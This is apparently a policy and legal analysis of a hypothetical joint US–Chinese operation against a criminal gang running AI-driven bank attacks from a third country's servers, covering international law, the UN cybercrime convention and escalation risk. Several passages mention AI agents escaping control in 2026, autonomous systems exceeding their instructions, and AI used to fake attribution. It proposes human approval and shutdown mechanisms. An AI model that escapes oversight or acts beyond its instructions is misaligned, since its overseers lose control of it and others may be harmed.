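An American company would face legal and political trouble if it gave customer records directly to Chinese police, and so would a Chinese company that gave them to the FBI. Each government should instead collect evidence from its own companies and share only what concerns the attack. It should ask the companies early to preserve the original records, because a judge may not accept a summary that was sufficient for intelligence purposes.

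Companies can also do something much milder than hacking the servers. A small hosting firm in the third state may rent its machines from a larger cloud company, which could suspend those machines under its contract even if the local government did nothing. The cloud company would need to avoid cutting off the host's innocent customers.

A US presidential memorandum of August 2026 creates a programme that lets authorised firms spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups under federal control. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the programme treats a group as a legitimate target unless American intelligence can clearly connect it to a foreign government. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that criminals and the state are hard to tell apart in Russia.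 Mistaking a state-linked group for ordinary criminals in China could ruin a joint plan, because Beijing would hold Washington responsible for what an authorised company did.

The two powers should therefore agree that companies will supply evidence and close accounts but will not enter the gang's servers. If either insists on using a contractor, it should tell the other in advance and make the contractor obey the same limits. The Just Security essay recommends further safeguards for AI agents, including tests on simulated networks, tamper-proof records and a way to shut the agent down. Given the escapes of summer 2026, the two powers should not let an agent act without human approval in their first joint operation.

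### The server case, decision by decision

Suppose the gang's new host still refuses to help, and assume that an operation would be lawful, which is far from certain. There are precedents for rivals sharing tips and asking a third state for help, but not for the joint approval, limits and review described below.

To agree on the facts, the two sides write a short record of the attacks, the servers involved and what they still don't know. Each signs only what it has confirmed for itself. They then need to find out which servers both have identified without revealing the rest of their lists. Exchanging hashes of the network addresses would not hide them, because IPv4, the older and still common kind of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could hash them all and compare the results. The two sides could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method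 that reveals only the entries two lists have in common.

Each side can remove a server from the target list without giving a reason, in case its own spies are watching that server. This rule also lets a government protect a gang it favours. If one side keeps removing the servers that matter most, the other should end the joint plan.

How the two powers should ask the third state again depends on why it refused. If its police lack the skills, the two powers can offer technicians and let local officers lead, as in Dubai. If it fears the request is a pretext for spying, matching evidence from two rivals may reassure it. If its officials protect the gang, a detailed request would warn the target, so the powers should repeat only what they have already disclosed and set a deadline of perhaps 48 hours.

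**Choosing the mildest sufficient act.** The powers need to define what counts as sufficient, or the operation will grow. In this case, the aim could be to identify who pays for the servers, find the backup servers and interrupt the attacks while the banks replace stolen passwords. Deleting the model would not help, since the gang can download it again. If no cloud company can suspend the machines, the powers could copy the payment and connection records for up to five days while the banks keep blocking known addresses. They could then take the servers offline, leaving the contents intact for the police.

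One power should enter the gang's servers while the other stays out and traces the gang's money at home. If both could do it, the better choice is the one with closer ties to the country hosting the servers, because it has more to lose from abusing its access. The servers probably hold stolen data about bank customers in both countries, and neither power will want the other to have its citizens' bank records. The acting power should give its partner the gang's payment and connection records, along with the data stolen from the partner's own banks. The partner can check for gaps in what it receives by looking for thefts its banks already know about.

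The plan should list the permitted servers and forbid tools that spread by themselves, changes to other customers' data and any other use of the access. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an accurate condition for relaxing a restriction is often hard to verify, and the same is true of conditions for stopping an operation. The real goal is that the gang is no longer dangerous, but nobody could confirm that. A date is easy to confirm, so the operation should end after seven days at the latest, or sooner if the servers are offline, either power objects, or the evidence points to a government behind the gang.

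**Notifying others.** Telling the host country beforehand could alert the gang, so the two powers should tell it as soon as the servers go offline. They should then give it the evidence and offer to help the hosting company restore anything they damaged. They should also warn victims in other countries whose data they find. They can issue a public statement like the one in Article XII once it would no longer endanger an arrest.

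After 30 days, the two sides should compare the number of attacks on the banks before and after the operation, and check how soon the gang returned and whether anyone else lost data or service. They should decide before the operation what would count as failure. If the gang was back within a week and the records identified nobody, another intrusion would be hard to justify, and the powers should instead focus on persuading hosting companies to close the gang's accounts faster.

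## Testing whether a joint operation is lawful

The plan for entering the gang's servers assumed that the operation would be lawful. It probably would not be, because the host country has refused and international law offers few excuses that fit an attack by criminals. Legal advisers would need to answer these questions in order:

1. Does the third state consent?
2. If not, has the UN Security Council authorised the operation?
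3. If not, would the operation breach the third state's sovereignty, the ban on intervention or the ban on force?
4. If so, does a recognised excuse apply?
5. Do the acting powers' own laws allow it?

Answering yes to the first or second question, or no to the third, usually settles whether the operation is lawful under international law. The fifth question still applies in every case.

The rules come from the UN Charter and from custom, meaning what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for a wrong and what can excuse it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies existing law to cyber operations. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber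 defence centre in Estonia. Neither text is a treaty, but government lawyers use both.

### Consent from the third state

Under Article 20 of the commission's articles, a state that validly consents to an act cannot treat it as a wrong, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. A host state's consent to copying payment records does not allow investigators to wipe the disks. The consent must come from someone entitled to give it for the state. A hosting company can give investigators access to its own machines, but it cannot waive its country's rights. Approval given after the operation may end the dispute, but it does not make the operation lawful.

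In the server case the new host has refused, so the answer is no unless a second request succeeds.

The two powers could also collect consent before any attack, as the United States did with its ship-boarding agreements under the Proliferation Security Initiative. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have a similar effect among its members.

### What the Security Council could authorise

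If the Security Council decides that a situation threatens international peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to impose measures on every member. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including the interruption of communications. The Council could therefore order the host state to disconnect the servers, or permit other states to do it. A decision needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto. If the United States and China agree, they still need seven more votes, and Russia, Britain or France could veto the decision.

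The UN Security Council has previously allowed rival powers to act against criminals on another state's territory. In June 2008 it voted unanimously to let foreign navies enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. Somalia's government had agreed, and the permission lasted six months. The resolution stated that it did not create customary international law. Within a year, American and Chinese warships were patrolling off Somalia. A resolution on the gang could also name one country and set an end date.

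But Somalia wanted help, and the pirates threatened a major shipping route. No published resolution has authorised a cyber operation, and *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* says the Council has very limited ability to agree on a response to malicious cyber activity.

Without a Security Council resolution, an agreement between two permanent members gives them no additional legal rights over the host state. Their veto power does protect them from some consequences, since either could block a resolution condemning the operation. The host would also struggle to sue, because neither power accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

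### Whether breaking into a server breaches sovereignty

Governments agree that sovereignty applies to computers on a state's territory, but they disagree about whether entering one without permission is unlawful in itself. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) treats sovereignty as a general principle that does not by itself prohibit cyber operations unless they already count as intervention. Britain restated this view a year later, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*. On this view, American officers could copy the gang's records without violating the host state's rights, because they would not be coercing its government.

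An overview by CCDCOE lists Britain as the only state to have adopted this position, with support from the US Department of Defense. The United States took a less definite position in a 2021 submission to the United Nations, saying that remote operations on foreign computers are not automatically unlawful, but that some could be unlawful even without force or coercion.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Iran and others take the opposite view. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry wrote that a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out a cyberattack on French systems or produces effects on French territory by digital means. In practice, France has been more flexible. That same year, French police took over a server in France that controlled a malicious program called Retadup, and used it to make the program delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them abroad. No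 government is known to have protested. States may tolerate a harmless clean-up even if they would not recognise a legal right to carry it out.

The African Union takes an even stricter position. In a January 2024 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, it considers any unauthorised state access to computers on another state's territory unlawful, even if it does no harm. It also rules out enforcement on foreign territory in response to attacks from there. It fears that only the most powerful states could use an exception.

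*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that cyber espionage is now very hard to defend as lawful, because the African Union's declaration represents 55 states. This probably overstates the effect of one declaration, since governments still spy widely. But if the gang's servers are in Africa, the host state is likely to say that the two powers' operation is unlawful.

The Tallinn Manual treats sovereignty as a rule, and its experts were unanimous on this. It judges a remote operation by how much damage it does and whether it takes over a function that belongs to the other government, such as policing. In an example close to the server case, police who take control of criminals' command servers in another state to gather evidence, without that state's consent, violate its sovereignty even if they break nothing. Spies who copy files from the same servers only to learn about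 the gang might not. The joint plan is meant to help with arrests, so under this test it would violate sovereignty unless the state where the servers are located consented.

| Act against the servers | British view | Tallinn Manual experts | African Union view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying records for a prosecution | No breach unless it coerces the host | Breach | Breach |
| Taking servers offline, data intact | No breach unless it coerces the host | Breach if done as policing | Breach |
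| Physically destroying servers | Possibly a use of force | Breach, possibly a use of force | Breach, possibly a use of force |

### Intervention and force

The ban on intervention protects matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system, but it prohibits only coercion. Chatham House (2019) defines coercion as behaviour that deprives a state of its free will to compel an outcome. The African Union sets a lower threshold, holding that a state can be coerced without losing all freedom of choice and that even a failed threat can be coercion.

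Copying the gang's files would not coerce the host, since the two powers want nothing from its government at that point. The earlier request is more of a problem, because if the powers give the host 48 hours to act and threaten to break in otherwise, the host could call this an attempt to dictate how it uses its police. The powers should leave out the threat and explain that the deadline is short because the gang moves fast.

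The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is unlikely to apply. Britain and the African Union both judge a cyber operation by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack, and taking rented servers offline injures nobody. But the African Union says that permanently disabling civilian objects may also count as force. Leaving the servers' disks intact therefore makes the operation less likely to count as force, as well as preserving evidence.

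### Why countermeasures fit badly

Under any view but Britain's, entering the servers would usually need a legal excuse. One such excuse is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful step that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer meet its obligations. For example, a state might suspend its duties under a trade treaty until the other party observes the treaty again.

Article 49 of the text annexed to a UN General Assembly resolution allows countermeasures only against the responsible state and only to induce it to comply. As far as possible, countermeasures must allow the wronged state to resume its own obligations afterwards. Other articles require countermeasures to be proportionate and forbid the use of force. The wronged state must normally first call on the responsible state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures to protect its rights.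 The UK government does not think notice is always required, because giving it could expose a secret capability or make the measure useless.

In the server case, a private gang is robbing the banks, and a state is responsible for a private group mainly when it instructs, directs or controls that group. Refusing to help foreign police is not enough. If investigators found that the host's officials were running the gang, the case for countermeasures would be much stronger, but the joint plan would then require the two powers to stop the operation.

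The operation also does little to induce the host to comply. The host will not know that the powers are copying the gang's records, so the copying puts no pressure on it. Taking the servers offline removes the danger directly, but gives the host no particular reason to behave differently next time. Pressure on the host would not be its main purpose, though lawyers could describe it that way.

### The host state's duty of care

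The two powers could argue that the host itself has breached a legal duty, known as "due diligence", by letting the gang operate. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

The African Union accepts this as a binding duty. A state that knows, or should have known, of the wrongful activity must take feasible measures against it, but does not have to succeed. The Tallinn Manual has a similar rule for operations with serious consequences for other states. Britain disagrees, arguing that because states adopted the matching UN norm as voluntary, there is not yet enough state practice to make it law. In 2019 Chatham House concluded that states needed to agree on what the duty would require in cyberspace before they could invoke it.

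This disagreement makes the operation harder for the two powers to justify. The African Union may agree that the host has failed in its duty, but it rejects foreign enforcement as a response and has reserved its position on countermeasures. Britain has little objection to entering the servers, but it would not accept that the host has breached a duty, which a countermeasure requires.

The 1949 Corfu Channel case shows how both states can be in the wrong. British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission, arguing that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but also ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. American and Chinese lawyers who wanted to copy the gang's records before they disappeared would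 make much the same argument as Britain.

The host could also argue that the African Union's text covers only acts by states. The text refers to stopping an "internationally wrongful act", which strictly only a state can commit, although other passages mention non-state actors. A poor country could argue that it lacks trained investigators. The powers can weaken that defence by offering technicians, so that the host could feasibly do more. They should also keep a record of the two matching requests to show what the host knew and when.

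### Countermeasures on behalf of others

If the host has breached a duty of care, the United States and China can each claim an injury of its own, because the gang attacked banks in both countries. If the gang had attacked only American banks, China would be taking countermeasures on behalf of the United States.

The International Law Commission left open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia argued that uninjured states may join in countermeasures against a serious cyber operation, while France rejected collective countermeasures. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts also rejected them. China could still close the gang's accounts and trace its money in Chinese banks, because neither would breach an obligation to the host state.

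### Necessity

Necessity is a better fit in principle, because it can excuse an act against a state that has done nothing wrong, but its conditions are strict. Under Article 25 of the commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation.

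The commission's commentary mentions the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off England in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its waters, to burn the remaining oil after other attempts to limit the spill had failed. In 1997 the International Court of Justice recognised the rule but refused to apply it to Hungary, which had abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. It found that the environmental dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

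The server case would probably fail for similar reasons. The banks can block known addresses and replace stolen passwords, so breaking in is not the only way to protect them. The plan also allows up to five days of secret copying, which makes it hard to argue that the danger is too urgent for diplomacy. The outcome might be different if the agent were about to shut down a country's payment system, or if thieves had a single copy of a model that could help make a pathogen. Erasing that copy within hours might be the only effective measure.

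Even then, the host could argue that the acting powers had contributed to the danger, for instance by poorly protecting the model that was stolen. A state that successfully pleads necessity may also still have to pay for the damage it caused. The two powers should offer to compensate innocent customers regardless of their lawyers' advice.

### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" argument

Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Britain counts a cyber operation as an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one, considering factors such as deaths, injuries and physical destruction. Stealing from banks is far less severe, so self-defence does not apply to the server case. It might apply if the gang caused an explosion at a chemical plant.

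States would also dispute whether they could lawfully act in a country that was not behind the attack. When the United States began bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014, it told the UN that states may defend themselves where a government is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Several allies made similar claims.

Supporters of this argument note that Article 51 does not specify who must commit the armed attack, and they argue that a state should not have to endure attacks because its neighbour is weak. Opponents reply that the acting state decides for itself whether the host has failed, so the exception could undo the ban on force. The African Union allows self-defence only when the attack is attributable to a state. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that a non-state group can commit an armed attack and that the victim state may respond on the territory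 of a host state that is unwilling or unable to stop the group.

This doctrine should not be extended to ordinary cybercrime, because even its supporters limit it to armed attacks. A host state that merely fails to help with a robbery case keeps its right to exclude foreign officers. Any state acting in self-defence must also report it to the Security Council immediately, so the two powers could not lawfully keep the operation secret.

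### Sharing responsibility for a joint wrong

If the operation is unlawful, the partner that stays out of the servers may still be responsible. Article 16 of the commission's articles makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, if the act would also be wrongful for the helping state to commit. Standing aside would rarely meet this test, but China would probably meet it if it gave American officers the password they used to enter the servers.

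When several states are responsible for the same wrong, Article 47 of the text annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution lets the victim pursue any of them. The victim cannot recover more than its loss, and the article leaves open whether one state can claim a contribution from another. If a joint US-Chinese operation did $3 million of damage to a hosting company, the company could claim the full amount from either Washington or Beijing, but no more than $3 million in total.

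Nauru used this approach against Australia, which had administered the island together with Britain and New Zealand and allowed phosphate mining to ruin much of the land. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed against Australia alone. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed 12 million.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the powers act separately. If each power disables half of a hosting company's machines and the company goes bankrupt, neither has caused the whole loss alone. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a set of proposals by scholars, would make both responsible when their wrongful acts contribute to an injury that cannot be divided. According to the principles, existing rules often make it very difficult to divide compensation between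 partners, so the two powers should agree in writing who pays for what. An equal split would be sensible for authorised acts, with each power paying in full for anything it does outside the plan.

### Warrants and other domestic authority

The FBI removed PlugX from American computers under court warrants. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the American criminal procedure rules has let one judge authorise remote searches in other court districts when a suspect has concealed a computer's location by technical means, or when an investigation of certain hacking crimes involves damaged computers in at least five districts. The second condition suits a clean-up of infected machines, because investigators would otherwise need a separate warrant in each district.

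The change did not give American judges authority over servers known to be abroad. But when a computer's location is hidden, investigators may search one in another country without knowing it. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant from Virginia to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries while investigating a child abuse website whose users had hidden their IP addresses.

American officers have also entered foreign servers deliberately. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a false job offer, recorded their passwords and used the passwords to copy files from the hackers' computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, ruling that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's computers in Russia. Russia's FSB opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for illegal access. An officer who breaks into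 the gang's servers could likewise face charges in the host country, even if a judge at home has approved the operation.

The American military and intelligence agencies have separate authority to operate abroad and would not normally need a warrant to access a foreign gang's server. But their methods and records may be secret, which would make the evidence harder to use at trial. Washington should therefore decide before the operation whether it mainly wants to disrupt the gang or convict its members.

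China's 2019 police regulations allow officers to collect published data online and data from remote computers inside China, but they do not cover data on a private server in a third country. A 2018 law forbids people and institutions in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official approval, so Beijing would need to approve the transfer of Chinese bank records before the FBI could use them in court.

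None of these approvals would excuse a breach of international law, because a state cannot justify a wrong against another country by showing that its own law allowed it.

### The route through the UN cybercrime convention

Police cooperation avoids most of these problems, and a new treaty may eventually make it easier. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) covers illegal access to computers, interference with data and computer-related theft. These offences would include the gang's attacks whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands.

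Each member country must have a contact point available around the clock. Other members can ask it to have data preserved for at least 60 days while they submit a full request for assistance. The contact points can also help locate suspects. Members may share information without waiting for a request, which would suit warnings received through the incident channel. They may ask the recipient to keep the information confidential. Members can also form joint investigation teams and confiscate equipment used in a crime.

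The host could still refuse assistance that it thinks would prejudice its "sovereignty, security, *ordre public* or other essential interests", but it must first discuss possible conditions with the requesting state, and it must give reasons. Under Article 5, the convention gives no country a right to carry out another government's functions on that government's territory. A member that ignored the request altogether would break a treaty obligation, which might support a modest countermeasure, but a reasoned refusal after consultation would give no such grounds.

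The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counts 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China signed on the first day, in October 2025. The United States has not signed, and the State Department told The Record at the time that it was still reviewing the treaty.

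Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also proposes holding companies liable for providing technical support or payment services that they knew, or should have known, criminals were using. Russia's draft is broader and includes the criminal use of AI, extremism and online undercover operations.

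The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before creating new offences. They are right about the gang, because existing offences already cover its break-ins and thefts. China's proposal on service providers could be more useful, since it might reach a hosting company that ignores repeated warnings. But its "should have known" standard could make companies close innocent customers' accounts to protect themselves, so a narrower rule based on specific notice would be better.

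Investigators can already use existing treaties. The UN convention against transnational organised crime, adopted in 2000, provides for legal assistance and joint investigations of serious crimes by organised groups. Almost all countries belong to it, including the United States and China. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States but not China, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The convention allows a member's investigators to access data stored in another member's territory if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. When the data is stored in a member country, American investigators might therefore lawfully obtain records from a cooperative hosting company even if that country's police will not help.

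### What China would have to accept

China's published position would make a joint operation hard to justify without the host state's consent. In a paper on cyber sovereignty, which CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* dates to December 2021, China says that no state may access another's digital infrastructure "without permission". It adds that unauthorised penetration of another state's networks may violate sovereignty and be wrongful under international law. American accusations of Chinese hacking suggest that Beijing does not always follow this rule, but the host state would still cite the paper when objecting to an operation.

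Two passages in the same paper leave some room for a joint operation, though neither amounts to a right to enter the host state. The first says that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine other states' security or interests, so Beijing could agree that the host had failed in its duty. The second says that applying sovereignty to particular circumstances "may require certain contextualization". The paper also claims "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a real connection to China, but it suggests asking other states for help in exercising it.

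China's most recent statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), takes a similar line. It calls for respect for "digital sovereignty" and opposes sabotage of critical infrastructure, including finance. It also rejects "small-circle governance" and rules that one country imposes on others. China submitted the paper in July to the first full meeting of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity between states, according to the ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). EU Cyber Direct notes that China is particularly sceptical of regional or small-group interpretations of international law and wants universal agreement. A private understanding with Washington about when to enter third countries' servers would be hard to reconcile with these positions.

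To join an operation without the host state's consent, Beijing would have to accept an exception that Washington could later use against it. American officials often say that the Chinese government tolerates hackers working from its territory. If a host's failure to stop criminals justified entering servers on its territory, the United States could use the same argument to enter servers in China. Beijing could try to limit the exception to cases that both powers approve, but a third state would have no reason to accept that only those two may decide.

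An operation with the host's consent would require no such change. The advance agreements on suspending rented servers could also cover supervised entry, as long as each host country set the limits, sent its own officers and kept the right to withdraw. In return, the powers could provide training, equipment and help with the country's own cybercrime cases, which the African Union says developing countries need in order to meet their duty of care. If a country declined such an agreement and later refused to act against a gang, the powers would still have no right to enter and could use only measures within their own jurisdiction.

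## Limiting escalation and other strategic costs

The host country's consent would make an operation against the gang's servers lawful, but the operation could still be unwise. For example, a nuclear power could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack, or a tool used in the operation could leak and do more damage than the gang did.

### Mistaking an operation for an attack

Spies and saboteurs break into a network in much the same way, so whoever finds an intruder can't tell at first whether the aim is spying or sabotage. The gang's hosting company might also carry traffic for a government ministry or an army. If Russian officers found American military hackers there, they would have to guess what the Americans wanted.

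How alarmed the officers should be depends partly on what they believed before. Suppose they had put the chance that the United States was preparing an attack at 2%, and that they consider such an intrusion ten times likelier if it is preparing one than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance rises to

(0.02 × 10) ÷ (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 17%.

Suppose Washington had told them that it would be entering criminals' servers in that country that week. The intrusion would then be less surprising, and they might consider it only twice as likely if an attack were coming as if one were not. Their estimate of the chance of an attack would rise to about 4%.

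| Believed chance of attack preparation | After an intrusion without notice | After an intrusion with notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal times) | 17% | 4% |
| 20% (a crisis) | 71% | 33% |

Notice also helps in a crisis, but a government that believes there is a one-in-three chance of attack might still strike first. The two powers should therefore suspend joint operations whenever either is in a military crisis with a nuclear-armed state.

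Notice of an operation works only if the recipient believes it, and a government planning an attack could send the same message as cover. The recipient is more likely to believe a notice if it specifies a country and a period of days, and if earlier operations stayed within their announced limits. Russia might warn a gang it protects, so the two powers could give Russia less detail or notify it only when the servers go offline.

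A mistake would be most dangerous near the networks that control nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system could exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang proposes banning AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

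An operation against a gang of bank robbers needs a stricter rule. The powers should stay out of any network that carries military traffic, even if a human approves the entry. If the gang's servers are on such a network, the powers should leave the matter to the host country.

Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised. Because Beijing has often not answered existing hotlines in a crisis, a message sent before an operation is probably more useful than an explanation afterwards.

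The acting power can also be the one that is mistaken. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. It began planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* called the report "entirely false".

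The planned interception was itself an antiproliferation operation. In the server case, each power signs only the facts it has confirmed for itself, which would catch many errors of this kind. This check would miss an error that both sides had taken from the same source, so each should also record where its evidence came from and whether a model wrote any of it.

### How often cyber operations lead to fighting

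So far, cyber operations have seldom escalated. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that victims mostly responded with restraint. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen rather few cyberattacks with a major impact.

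In a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. In war games at the US Naval War College, players usually waited to launch cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun, because they feared escalation.

Governments have used cyber operations to avoid a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

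But victims do sometimes retaliate by the same means. American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of 46 companies, most of them banks, with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Many American officials regarded this as revenge for Stuxnet. A joint operation to protect banks could lead to more attacks on them if it angered a government with hackers.

The historical record also can't rule out a small chance that an operation will start a war. If none of 272 independent operations started one, the true chance per operation could still be as high as about 1%, by a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. At 1% each, the chance that at least one of 100 operations would start a war is 63%. The real figure is probably much lower, because wars rarely begin by accident. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes the historical evidence for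 this as strong in his essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). But governments also tend to avoid the operations they consider most likely to escalate, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if they carried those out.

### Whether AI changes the record

Governments have probably shown restraint partly because cyber operations have been slow. A government that wanted to retaliate often needed months to find a way into its target's systems, and by then the anger had passed. AI agents can shorten this preparation. Jiang warns that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, and the other side might treat the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what happened.

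AI could also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods. A criminal gang could use this to make a robbery look like part of the joint operation.

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. If he is right, a government with such forces can take time to investigate an intrusion before it responds. He also thinks that if each side fears the other has hacked its military systems, both may trust those systems less and hesitate to start a war. Mueller cautions, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

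The record is therefore reassuring about slow operations in which people make the decisions, like the one planned against the gang, but much less so about automated exchanges. The two powers could agree to let their defensive systems block traffic and isolate machines automatically, but to require a person to order any action on someone else's network.

### Tools that spread or leak

Stuxnet's makers aimed it at Iranian centrifuges, but by September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. Most suffered no damage because the program attacked only equipment like that at Natanz. But its makers had lost control of where it spread, and anyone with an infected machine could study the code.

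Hacking tools can do more harm once other people have them. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published a set of tools that included EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used to exploit a flaw in Windows. A month later, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack that June. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

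AI probably makes such leaks more harmful because it gives defenders less time before criminals reuse a captured hacking tool. GLM-5.3 could already turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, and a captured tool reveals more about how to carry out an attack than a fix does.

The safest way into the gang's servers is one that works nowhere else, such as a gang member's own password. If the operation depends on a flaw in widely used software, the powers should report the flaw to the software's maker as soon as the operation ends. The maker should then deliver the fix to as many users as possible before publishing the details. If officers use an AI agent, they should keep its model on their own machines so that nobody can copy it from the servers they enter.

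### What a partner can learn

A partner can learn how a tool works by observing its use, without being given it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traffic it recorded during an American attack. If American officers enter servers that China is watching, China could reconstruct their tools in the same way.

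Sharing information can also expose its source. In May 2017 President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. American newspapers reported that Israel had supplied the information after hacking the bomb-makers' computers, and had not agreed to let Russia have it. Trump was trying to help Russia against a common enemy, but he put an ally's source at risk. Before either power passes on a tip about the gang, it should get permission from whoever supplied the information.

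Sharing an unrepaired software flaw is as risky in a joint plan as in an alert. Once Washington has shown Beijing a flaw, both are safer if the maker repairs it, because neither can trust the other not to use it. A country that shares a flaw therefore usually loses it for every future operation, which is a lot to give up to catch one gang.

A partner could also use the operation as cover for spying. It might add servers unrelated to the gang to the target list, copy data about other customers, or leave a backdoor. The agreed target list makes it harder to add unrelated servers, and dividing up the stolen bank data limits the copying. A backdoor is difficult to detect from outside, so after police have preserved the evidence, the hosting company should rebuild the machines from clean software before any customer uses them again.

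### Targets that hide or hurry

Targets also adapt after an operation. A gang that loses rented servers may buy its own, where no hosting company can see what it does, and keep its copies of the model in more places. It may also try to steal as much as it can before the next raid.

A state has more ways to adapt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi side, concluded that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor turned a hesitant effort into a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. Perry World House (2026) observes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and pressure it into giving up its programme have not succeeded so far.

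Simple arithmetic shows when sabotage backfires. Suppose a programme needs another 24 months and an operation sets it back by six. If its government is frightened into working 25% faster, it finishes the 30 months of work in 24, and the saboteurs have gained nothing. If it works faster still, they have made matters worse. In general, sabotage gains time only if

the speed-up it provokes < setback ÷ time remaining.

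The same setback to a programme with six months left would be worthwhile unless the programme then more than doubled its speed. Late sabotage is therefore harder to make up for, but the saboteurs have less time to try again if it fails, and the target is more likely to have protected its work by then.

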